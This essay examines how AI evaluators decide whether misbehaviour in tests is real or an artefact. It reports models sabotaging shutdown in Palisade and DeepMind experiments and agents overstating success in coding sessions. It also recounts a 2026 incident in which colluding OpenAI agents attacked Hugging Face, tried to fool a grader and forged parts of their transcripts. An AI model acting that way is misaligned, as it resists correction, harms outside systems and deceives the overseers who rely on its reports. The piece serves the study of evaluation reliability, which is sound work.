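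Even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about motive. The step may have made cheating more likely, or it may have been the first sign that o3 was already inclined to cheat. Gerson and Aditya claim to have found a cause in the structure of the run and make no claim about the model's reasoning.

Another of their experiments varied only the price of a hint. As the price rose, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated more and bought fewer hints. A gradual response like this is harder to dismiss as confusion about the task than a difference between two prompts, but it comes from a game with only 20 runs at each price.

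### When removing a feature removes the behaviour

Many disputes about artefacts turn on one argument:

1. A behaviour occurs in a test that has a certain feature.
2. When evaluators remove the feature and change nothing else, the behaviour disappears.
3. So the feature produced the behaviour.
4. So the behaviour was an artefact.

The second premise needs enough runs, since a behaviour that is absent from 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%. It also requires that nothing else changed, which is hard to ensure when the feature is a sentence in a prompt. *Why Did My Model Do That?* calls careful changes to the prompt or environment by far its most effective way of verifying a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change altered. An added sentence may resolve a conflict between instructions, but it may also reveal to the model which behaviour the evaluators are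 watching for.

The third step is sound if "produced" means that the behaviour would not have occurred in this test without the feature. A feature can produce behaviour in this sense without being its whole cause. For example, if two models receive the same ambiguous instruction and only one misbehaves, something about the models must explain the difference.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Engineers can't dismiss a bridge's swaying because it happens only in strong wind. The argument also needs the premise that the feature will be absent from the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. This is true of a leaked answer key, because nobody who hires an agent to fix a new bug has the answer on file, but not of an ambiguous instruction, because people often give ambiguous instructions.

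### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (July 2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with attempts to turn them off. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

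Critics objected that the models had been told to finish the problems, which they couldn't do once shut down. Palisade had already tested an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. After the criticism, it tried four clearer wordings. One added that the model should comply even if it had not completed the task, another put this in capitals, and the strongest gave the instruction priority over every other. Resistance fell but often persisted. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

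Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that led to shutdown.

| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
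| That allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

A model counted as non-compliant even if it only tried to submit its answers early or looked around before complying, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

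Besides changing the order of priority, the clarified prompt told the model to continue requesting tasks, because DeepMind's researchers had noticed that it sometimes did nothing, thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore reflect clearer directions about how to comply. The last version in the table avoids this problem by restoring the original instructions and removing the conflict, so the model's full compliance there is good evidence that the conflict mattered.

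A reader commenting on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reported similar results with a prompt that presented the exercise as a scored task in which the model earned points for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, codex-mini avoided shutdown once, and o3 and o4-mini never did. The reader had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 is the better test of whether the prompt works in general.

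BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week student project, used Palisade's code to test o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with wording modelled on DeepMind's. The project changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered.

Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain one of Palisade's results. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. DeepMind's similar warning had no effect, but DeepMind gave it only alongside clear priorities. Both findings could be explained by a weak preference against shutdown that clear instructions override, or by a dramatic warning making the models more likely to treat the situation as a puzzle. Palisade considered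 the warning unrealistic and thought the models probably recognised it as fiction.

The transcripts offer some support for the puzzle explanation. In 89% of the cases where Gemini had advance notice and still failed to comply, the transcript included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so Palisade had to ask those models afterwards to explain their behaviour. Some of the explanations cited an instruction to override the shutdown, when the actual instruction was the opposite.

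Google DeepMind concluded that the environment had too many confounders to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation, though it did not rule out a mild preference. Critics objected in the comments on its post that a model that reasons "I can't finish if I'm turned off" is already using the logic that makes self-preservation useful for almost any goal. They argued that a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it, and that developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a future model might find.

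A defender of the DeepMind analysis distinguished a model that protects its current task from one with a goal of its own that persists across settings. The first kind is much easier to manage if adding a sentence to the prompt reliably stops the behaviour. The critic answered that a model could work out the value of staying switched on in each new task, and would then behave in much the same way without a lasting goal. They disagreed mainly about whether people will be able to control future models by stating constraints in plain language, which neither set of experiments tested.

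Another commenter questioned whether the instructions were ambiguous, arguing that someone told before a maths quiz to let go of the pen if anyone takes it would not normally hide the pen. The reply compared the test to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end early might well be part of the game.

In this case, the four-step argument supports a narrower conclusion than "artefact". The experiments undermine the claim that these models resisted because they valued their own survival, but not the claim that some 2025 models would interfere with a shutdown when they had a task to finish and nobody had made the priority clear. Deployed agents will often face that combination, and Google DeepMind accepts that it creates a risk of accidents. The feature also can't explain why the models differed. In Palisade's first tests, Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 never resisted, even without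 an instruction to allow the shutdown.

*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* lists conflicting directives as an easily overlooked confounder. A commenter proposed a better test of survival as a motive, which would keep the instructions clear and give the model a competing goal through training. A defender of the DeepMind work expected this test to produce stronger resistance.

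### Whether any success counts

People who would count any success reject the idea that an artefact can inflate a score. They argue that real attackers and programmers use whatever works, including the internet, so evaluators who discard successes achieved in unexpected ways will underestimate what an agent can do in the world.

Like Kirgis and colleagues, CAISI replies that an evaluation has to predict results elsewhere, and an agent that copied a published fix will have nothing to copy when it meets a new bug. CAISI adds that counting copied fixes as passes makes comparisons unfair to models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

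This reply works for copied answers because that route exists only in the test. It is weaker when the route would also exist outside the test. For example, CAISI's old rules for CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up "additional vulnerability details". CAISI has since rewritten the rules to let agents download the target's source code, which it considered reasonable because human researchers often do so. The objection is correct for routes like this one, and excluding them would artificially lower the score.

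The crashed servers on CVE-Bench fall between artefact and genuine behaviour, since the owner of a real server would suffer an outage whether or not the agent had exploited the specified vulnerability. A pass of this kind is some evidence that the agent can disrupt a poorly protected server, but no evidence that it can exploit that vulnerability. CAISI now instructs agents that such an attempt will count as a failure, which is right for a benchmark of exploitation skill. A team assessing the risk of disruption should record the crash as a separate finding and check whether the same attack would work against a server with ordinary defences.

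## How expert reviewers reach a verdict

Rerunning a task can show that a pass depended on a leaked answer, but people have to judge whether an agent cheated by opening a folder that nobody told it to avoid, and they may read the same transcript differently. AI evaluators have published parts of a procedure for turning several opinions into one verdict. Clinical trials, which often use expert committees to classify disputed medical events, provide some of the missing parts.

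### The procedure

Suppose a team wants to know which of the 33 flagged transcripts in the earlier example show cheating. It could take seven steps:

1. Choose reviewers who could have done the task themselves, since a reader who doesn't know the software may not recognise a shortcut.
2. Write a rubric that defines cheating and gives examples on both sides of the line.
3. Hide the scanner's verdict, the result the team expects and, if the review compares models, the name of the model.
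4. Have at least two people label each transcript on their own and cite the lines that decided it.
5. Compare the labels.
6. Discuss the splits, and send any that remain to someone who doesn't know the earlier verdicts.
7. Record the final verdict, the reasons and any dissent.

AI evaluators have written most about the first four steps. In their log-analysis guide, Dubois and colleagues say that one careful person can label an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but subjective features, such as how harmful a response is, need several raters because people disagree and have biases. Ideally, the raters know neither the scanner's output nor the result the researcher expects. Researchers who check their own scanners should also shuffle the transcripts, because order can affect ratings.

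Deciding whether an agent cheated has an objective part and a subjective part. For example, one person can establish whether the agent opened a particular folder, and several can then judge whether opening it broke the rules.

The guide's example, the refusal scanner, uses a single rater because refusals are fairly objective. The scanner's near-perfect score therefore measures how well it agrees with that one rater, and nobody checked how well a second rater would agree with the first.

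Kirgis and colleagues suggest using a "funnel" to develop the rubric. The team starts with a general question, reads example transcripts to find what might confuse the answer, and narrows the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. For cheating, the conditions might be that the agent used something the instructions excluded and would not have passed without it. Reviewers then need the full instructions the agent received to tell whether it broke a rule.

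Blinding matters because a reviewer who knows that a scanner gave a run 9 out of 10 for cheating may look for evidence of cheating and stop after finding some. Blinding is rarely complete, because reviewers can often tell from a transcript which model wrote it, and those who are shown only flagged runs can guess the scanner's verdict.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro includes an unusually full account of a review panel. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Five software engineers, trained on the types of fault and on borderline cases, then reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automated analysis, then assigned a label and a severity. They escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases.

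In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks several times each, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

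The engineers formed their first impressions independently of the automated analysis, but their final labels may not have been independent, so the 74% could overstate how often the two routes would agree if each were used alone. Neither route covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken leaves out any faults the filter missed. On the other hand, engineers who know that a filter flagged every task they review may find faults too readily.

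An earlier audit used a different rule for combining opinions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and if any one of them flagged an issue, an additional team checked it. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material faults. In one of them, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description did not include that name, so a correct solution could fail because it used a different one.

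Sending a problem to a second team whenever even one engineer flags it is a good way to find faults that are easy to miss. Suppose each engineer has a 50% chance of noticing a fault. At least one of six will notice it 98% of the time, but four or more will notice it only 34% of the time. This approach also produces many false alarms. If each engineer wrongly flags a sound problem 10% of the time, at least one of six will do so for 47% of sound problems. The result therefore depends heavily on the second team, and OpenAI doesn't report how many flags that team rejected or how it settled its own disagreements.

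The audit also shows how much a smaller panel can miss. When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones. The 82 problems make up 16% of the 500 that remained. The later engineers had an advantage because a strong model's repeated failures had already shown which problems were suspicious. They may also have applied a stricter standard.

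Some teams use a second model as the second reader. The 2026 study that found severe misconduct in nearly 2% of real coding sessions used Claude Opus 5 as its judge. While refining the rubric, the researchers gave each case the judge had called severe to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the strongest argument it could that the misconduct hadn't occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubric. This check can remove false alarms but can't find severe cases the judge missed, because the second model receives only cases already called severe. The second model is also shown the first verdict, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a blind reader's.

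### What clinical trials add

Drug trials face a similar problem when the outcome needs interpretation. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* (Cook, Deane and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a trial of a drug meant to prevent serious bleeding in the upper digestive tract of intensive-care patients. Hospitals send the records of every suspected bleed to a committee, which decides which bleeds meet the trial's definition. Committee members don't know which patients received the drug, which hospital sent the records or what their colleagues decided.

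Before adjudicating, ten committee members practised by independently assessing ten suspected bleeds and then discussing how they had read the definition. They reached 80% agreement on a second set of ten, then returned to the first ten and agreed on all of them. This is weaker evidence than 100% agreement on new cases, because the members had already discussed the definition at length and could change their earlier answers. Even agreement on ten out of ten new cases would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

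In the main trial, two members assess each case. If they disagree, they discuss it by video. If they still disagree, a third member assesses the case without knowing the earlier verdicts, and that member's verdict is final. If the third member agrees with neither of the others, all three discuss the case before the third member decides.

AI evaluators could borrow the practice rounds, the blind third reader and the rule set in advance about whose verdict is final. OpenAI's engineers also had training, but the company doesn't explain in its account of the SWE-Bench Pro audit who settled the escalated cases. Cook and colleagues also plan to publish how often the adjudicators agreed, and to compare the trial's result based on the committee's verdicts with the one based on the hospitals' reports.

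*Validation of electronic health record-based International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis*, a study of software that detects bleeding in medical records, is a closer parallel to testing a scanner. The reviewers judged 433 cases without knowing the software's results. A nurse and a cardiologist both reviewed the first 20 cases, and once their agreement reached 90%, the nurse reviewed the rest alone and took unclear cases to the cardiologist. This saves a lot of expert time, but 90% agreement on 20 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%.

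The effect of adjudication depends on what reviewers have to interpret. In seven heart-failure trials covered by *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the deaths that hospitals had reported as cardiovascular, but only 62% to 88% of the reported hospital stays for heart failure. These figures leave out any events the hospitals failed to report.

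Disagreement about individual cases doesn't always affect a trial's conclusion. In *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central raters gave stroke patients different disability scores in 25.8% of cases, yet the estimated effects of the three treatments were similarly neutral with either set of scores. Misratings that affect both groups equally tend to change the comparison between them very little. This helps AI evaluators when they compare two models under blind review, but not when they need to know how often one model cheats or whether a single alarming act happened. Cook and colleagues concede that nobody has definitively shown that adjudication makes trials better at detecting treatment effects.

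### Settling a split

When reviewers disagree, a team can combine their labels in several ways.

| Method | What happens after a split | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label wins | The majority can outvote the one person who noticed the decisive line |
| Consensus discussion | The reviewers talk until they agree | Confident or senior people can sway the others |
| Delphi method | The reviewers rate again after seeing an anonymous summary of ratings and reasons | It is slow, and people may move towards the middle without new evidence |
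| Senior tie-breaker | One designated person decides | The verdict depends on that person's errors |
| Statistical model | The analysis estimates each reviewer's leniency and adjusts for it | It needs many labels and can't detect errors that every reviewer makes |

Voting works well when reviewers make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority vote of five about 94%. On a transcript that misleads most readers, adding voters makes the verdict more likely to be wrong. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of spotting a well-hidden shortcut, a majority vote of three will catch it 35% of the time and a majority vote of five 32%. For rare and dangerous behaviour, a team should therefore re-examine every credible positive label instead of letting the majority overrule it.

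Discussion can alert reviewers to a line that only one of them noticed. It works better if they write down their verdicts first, since otherwise the first speaker may decide the verdict for everyone. In the statin trial described in *Rationale and design of discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults*, one of the two adjudicators writes a detailed explanation and the other reviews it. A written explanation also leaves a record of why the verdict changed.

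The Delphi method is meant to let reviewers exchange reasons without social pressure. Each reviewer rates the transcript privately and gives reasons. A coordinator returns a summary without names, and the reviewers rate again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the ratings stop changing. Dubois and colleagues list the method as an option for subjective labels but don't give an example of its use. It is probably too slow for hundreds of transcripts, though it could suit a few cases on which a major finding depends. The coordinator should also report the spread of the final ratings, because a panel split between 1 and 9 can have the same average as one that agrees on 5.

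The choice of tie-breaker also matters. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, reviewers who can't agree discuss the case with the committee's chair. In the bleeding trial, the blind third reader doesn't hear the other reviewers' arguments. Hearing them makes the chair less likely to miss a point that one reviewer found, but more likely to defer to whoever argued best.

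A team short of experts can vary the number of reviewers from case to case. *The effect of SENATOR*, the protocol of a trial on adverse drug reactions, has one blinded reviewer check cases that the local investigator considers clear-cut, and adds another if that reviewer disagrees. Doubtful cases go to two reviewers from the start, and up to five people may review an event. Nobody reviews cases from their own hospital.

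### Why 90% agreement can be poor agreement

Teams often report the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree, which can make a review of rare behaviour look much more reliable than it is. Suppose two reviewers label 100 transcripts:

| | B: cheating | B: no cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheating | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no cheating | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts. But if each reviewer had picked ten transcripts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, mostly because neither picked them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

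κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Both reviewers say "cheating" 10% of the time and "no cheating" 90% of the time, so:

p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. If they had instead agreed on 45 positives and 45 negatives, agreement would still be 90%, but the agreement expected by chance would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

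Careful reviewers can still have a low kappa. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the benign runs, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the runs are true cases, the reviewers agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 4% are true cases, agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.36. Kappa falls, even though the reviewers are just as skilled, because a larger share of their flags are false and they rarely flag the same benign run.

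So a team can't compare the kappa from a balanced test set with the kappa from ordinary runs. When the data are skewed, Cook and colleagues plan to use phi, which depends less on how rare the event is. For the 100 transcripts in the table, phi is about 0.61.

The clearest report gives the counts. Of the 15 transcripts that either reviewer called cheating, both reviewers agreed on only five. With so little evidence, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

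The same problem affects how we interpret a large review by clinicians. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental distress. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but doesn't report kappa. At 75% agreement, kappa would be 0.5 if the clinicians considered half of the responses undesirable, but about 0.22 if they considered only a fifth undesirable.

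The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Random disagreement would tend to shrink such a difference rather than create it, so the finding could hold even if the clinicians' ratings had low reliability. This assumes the clinicians didn't know which model had written each response, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they knew.

### Separating leniency from noise

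Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements go in one direction. Suppose reviewer A flags five of the 100 transcripts, and reviewer B flags the same five and ten more. They still agree on 90, and kappa is 0.46, almost the same as before. But in all ten disagreements, B flagged the transcript and A didn't. If the splits were random, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 times, so B almost certainly has a lower threshold for calling something cheating. The reviewers can fix this by agreeing on a threshold, whereas random splits call for clearer evidence or more readers.

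Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a UK AISI framework that estimates such patterns with regression. It is mainly for checking model graders against people, but it can also compare people with one another. For scores from 1 to 10, the simplest version is:

logit(P(score ≤ j)) = c_j − φ, where φ = β₀ + β₁X

X is +1 for the model grader and −1 for the human. The cutpoints c_j divide an underlying scale into the ten possible scores, and φ is the position on that scale. A negative β₁ means the model grader is stricter, and the gap between the two graders is 2β₁. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for the gap. If the whole range lies within about 0.18 of zero, the two graders count as practically equivalent under a common convention.

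The team can also add a term for each transcript to estimate how strongly it suggests cheating to graders in general. A term for each pairing of grader and transcript shows whether a grader is unusually strict about particular transcripts. Other terms can test whether a model grader favours longer answers or answers from its own model family. The team can estimate these biases in the same analysis that compares the models under evaluation, so the comparison reflects uncertainty about the graders.

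The worked examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large these biases are in real safety evaluations. The framework also can't determine which grader is right. If a model grader gives lower scores than a person, the model may be too strict or the person too generous. If both overlook the same trick, the analysis won't detect a problem.

### When closer reading doesn't help

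Two reviewers can give a transcript different labels for four reasons. One of them may have made a mistake, for example by missing a command in the middle of an 800-message run. They may have noticed the same things but weighed them differently. The transcript may lack the evidence they need, or the definition may not cover the case.

Reviewers can correct a mistake by reading more closely, and they can often resolve a difference in how they weigh the evidence by considering each other's reasons. Closer reading doesn't help when evidence is missing or a definition is faulty. In those cases, reviewers can spend hours in discussion and reach a consensus that depends more on their patience than on the facts.

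The lines each reviewer cites help to tell the four apart. If one reviewer cites a command that the other never mentioned, the other probably missed it. If both cite the same lines and agree on what happened, they should check whether they are applying the same definition before arguing about the verdict. If both write that they can't tell, they need more evidence.

In the study of real coding sessions, the researchers often couldn't judge how much a skipped test mattered because they didn't have the full codebase. Some users seemed to accept an agent's shortcuts, but the transcripts didn't show whether they approved or hadn't noticed. Under the rubric, the judge had to treat unknown consequences as not severe. This rule avoids unfair accusations, but it may have caused severe cases to be undercounted. Reviewers of a controlled evaluation can gather more evidence by inspecting the environment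 or rerunning the task.

If the evidence no longer exists, the verdict should be "undetermined", and the team should decide in advance how to count it. In *CT-derived body composition as a predictor of supervised exercise therapy response*, a medical study protocol, cases that two surgeons can't classify count one way in the main analysis and the other way in a second.

A definition can fail to settle a case even when everyone has all the facts. In one of the coding sessions, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working". The new version of the site had gone live, but the page was behind a login and the agent never saw it. Readers could disagree over whether the agent claimed a check it hadn't made or was only describing the code, which did contain the link. The study's rubric counts this as overstating success, but not severely, and marks it as a "tough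 call".

The judge was to mark a case as a "tough call" only if the arguments on each side were about equally strong, so that repeated judgements would split roughly in half, or if the judge had reversed its own verdict along the way. It wasn't enough that a stricter reader might disagree. This keeps the category narrow, but it still combines cases that need a better definition with cases that are simply close. A reviewer should record which kind each case is.

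When a disagreement exposes a gap in the definition, the team should change the rubric as well as settle the case. Dubois and colleagues suggest clarifying ambiguous categories or adding intermediate levels. The committee in the bleeding trial similarly ruled in its practice rounds that traces of blood detectable only under a microscope or by a chemical test don't count as even minor bleeding. After such a change, someone has to recheck the cases labelled under the old definition, or the final counts will mix two standards.

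### Who judges the judges?

One objection to the whole procedure is that the checking would never end. If evaluators can't trust a score until a scanner has checked the transcript, they can't trust the scanner until people have checked its labels, and those people make mistakes too, so somebody should check them. Kirgis and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that model judges may bring back the original problems in the judging itself. They also acknowledge that the process can be expensive, because a leading model may have to read million-token transcripts several times while the team refines its rubric, and that the money might be better spent on more runs or more tasks.

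They reply that checking is easier than doing, so a model that can't reliably carry out a task over thousands of steps may still recognise one specific behaviour in a fixed stretch of text. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than additional runs, and that log analysis only needs to provide useful information at a reasonable cost, not perfect verdicts.

This is convincing for behaviour that is obvious in the transcript, such as a refusal, but less so when the agent's account is misleading. Scanners missed the altered clock in METR's data and accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. Recognising those cases meant doubting the transcript, which may be as hard as the original task.

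The team can test reviewers' judgments instead of relying on further opinions. If reviewers decide that a pass depended on a file, the team can remove the file and rerun the task. If they claim to recognise cheating, the team can insert known cases and count how many the reviewers find.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve as written. Either the verdicts were wrong or the model had information that wasn't in the problem descriptions. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the Django framework had introduced it. This supports OpenAI's verdict on that task, though not necessarily on the other 30.

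No experiment can settle the case of the unmentioned folder, because the answer depends on what the evaluators meant to forbid. Someone with authority over the evaluation has to decide it by stating a rule.

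## When developers and outside evaluators disagree

When a developer and an outside evaluator disagree, there may be nobody with authority over both. The developer holds the transcripts, knows how it trained the model and has a commercial interest in the verdict. The evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show, may need permission to publish it, and usually wants to work with the developer again.

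### The terms of METR's evaluations

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

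METR defends the review because it wants developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. But even a review limited to confidentiality can remove evidence that matters in a dispute. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the risks of its gpt-oss models. METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to describe how OpenAI had followed up on a recommendation about its risk thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats pre-release drafts as confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism. OpenAI did publish its own account of which recommendations it had applied and why.

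### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The dispute is about why they attacked.

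In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and outside investigators published a 91-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI described the behaviour as reward hacking, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The outside investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

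Their main reason is that the agents no longer needed the answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. For many of them, that vulnerability could not produce the flag. So they looked for a way to fool the grader, and hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. In fact, OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

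To estimate how common each motive was, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals.

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 | About 30 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both motives, so the disagreement is mostly about which came first. The order would reverse if about 16 of the "grader" labels in the last column were wrong. That many errors are possible because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want the record of another run either for its solution or for clues about the grader. The 100 agents had also joined within an hour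 of one another and read the same messages, so they may not represent the other 600.

OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to the investigators' view. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag. In many cases, their beliefs about the grader kept them attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. So these beliefs probably better explain why the agents persisted, although some may have started out looking for solutions.

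The reason agents attack other systems affects what evaluators should fix. If they are looking for solutions, keeping the solutions off the internet might help. If they attack because their task is impossible and they are mistaken about how it will be graded, hiding the solutions would leave both causes in place.

Neither August account supports a suggestion in Fortune's July article that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical but very rarely held back.

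### What each side could see

The two groups worked from different evidence.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the incident | Its own systems and logs | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Training records | Yes, within a review of millions of runs | Outside the agreed scope |
| Period | May to July | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the data from July 7 onwards |
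| The main model involved | Developed it, then restricted it from research use | Could not query it |
| Control over publication | Its own | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

OpenAI had the training records, so it could investigate where the behaviour came from. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model. Wijk and colleagues could not check this. Their agreement also did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

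At OpenAI's request, the agreement did include the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. A developer has an interest in this question because a faulty test can shift some of the blame from the model. It was still a fair question, and both groups concluded that impossible tasks had contributed. OpenAI identified 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

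ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to solve as intended. If they are right, OpenAI's models have been credited with solving at least 71 of those tasks. That could have happened, since the grader accepted flags obtained by any route, but the estimate may also be too high.

The investigators gained access to more transcripts over three visits to OpenAI's offices, totaling six days. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators calculated that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for the message board, some of which were already in the first set. To test whether the combined set was complete,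 the investigators had AI agents trace 100 random messages to their senders, and 99 of the senders were in the set.

The investigators learned only from the larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first visit would have missed this, no matter how carefully the investigators had read what they were given.

The two groups also describe the falsification differently. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which a tool appeared to return something that the recorded command had not produced. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the fact, because a log can accurately record a forged result. But a reviewer who relies on the transcript will still be misled. The investigators found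 only forgeries that were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

A direct exchange might have resolved this. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report, and it commented on drafts of the outside report. However, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model to read the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it misled them. A model from another developer would have removed this conflict, though it could have made similar mistakes.

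### Independence against inside knowledge

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It allowed them to publish thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning and had them paraphrase the rest. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. At the top of the report, they state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because readers can learn whether a redaction matters without learning what was redacted.

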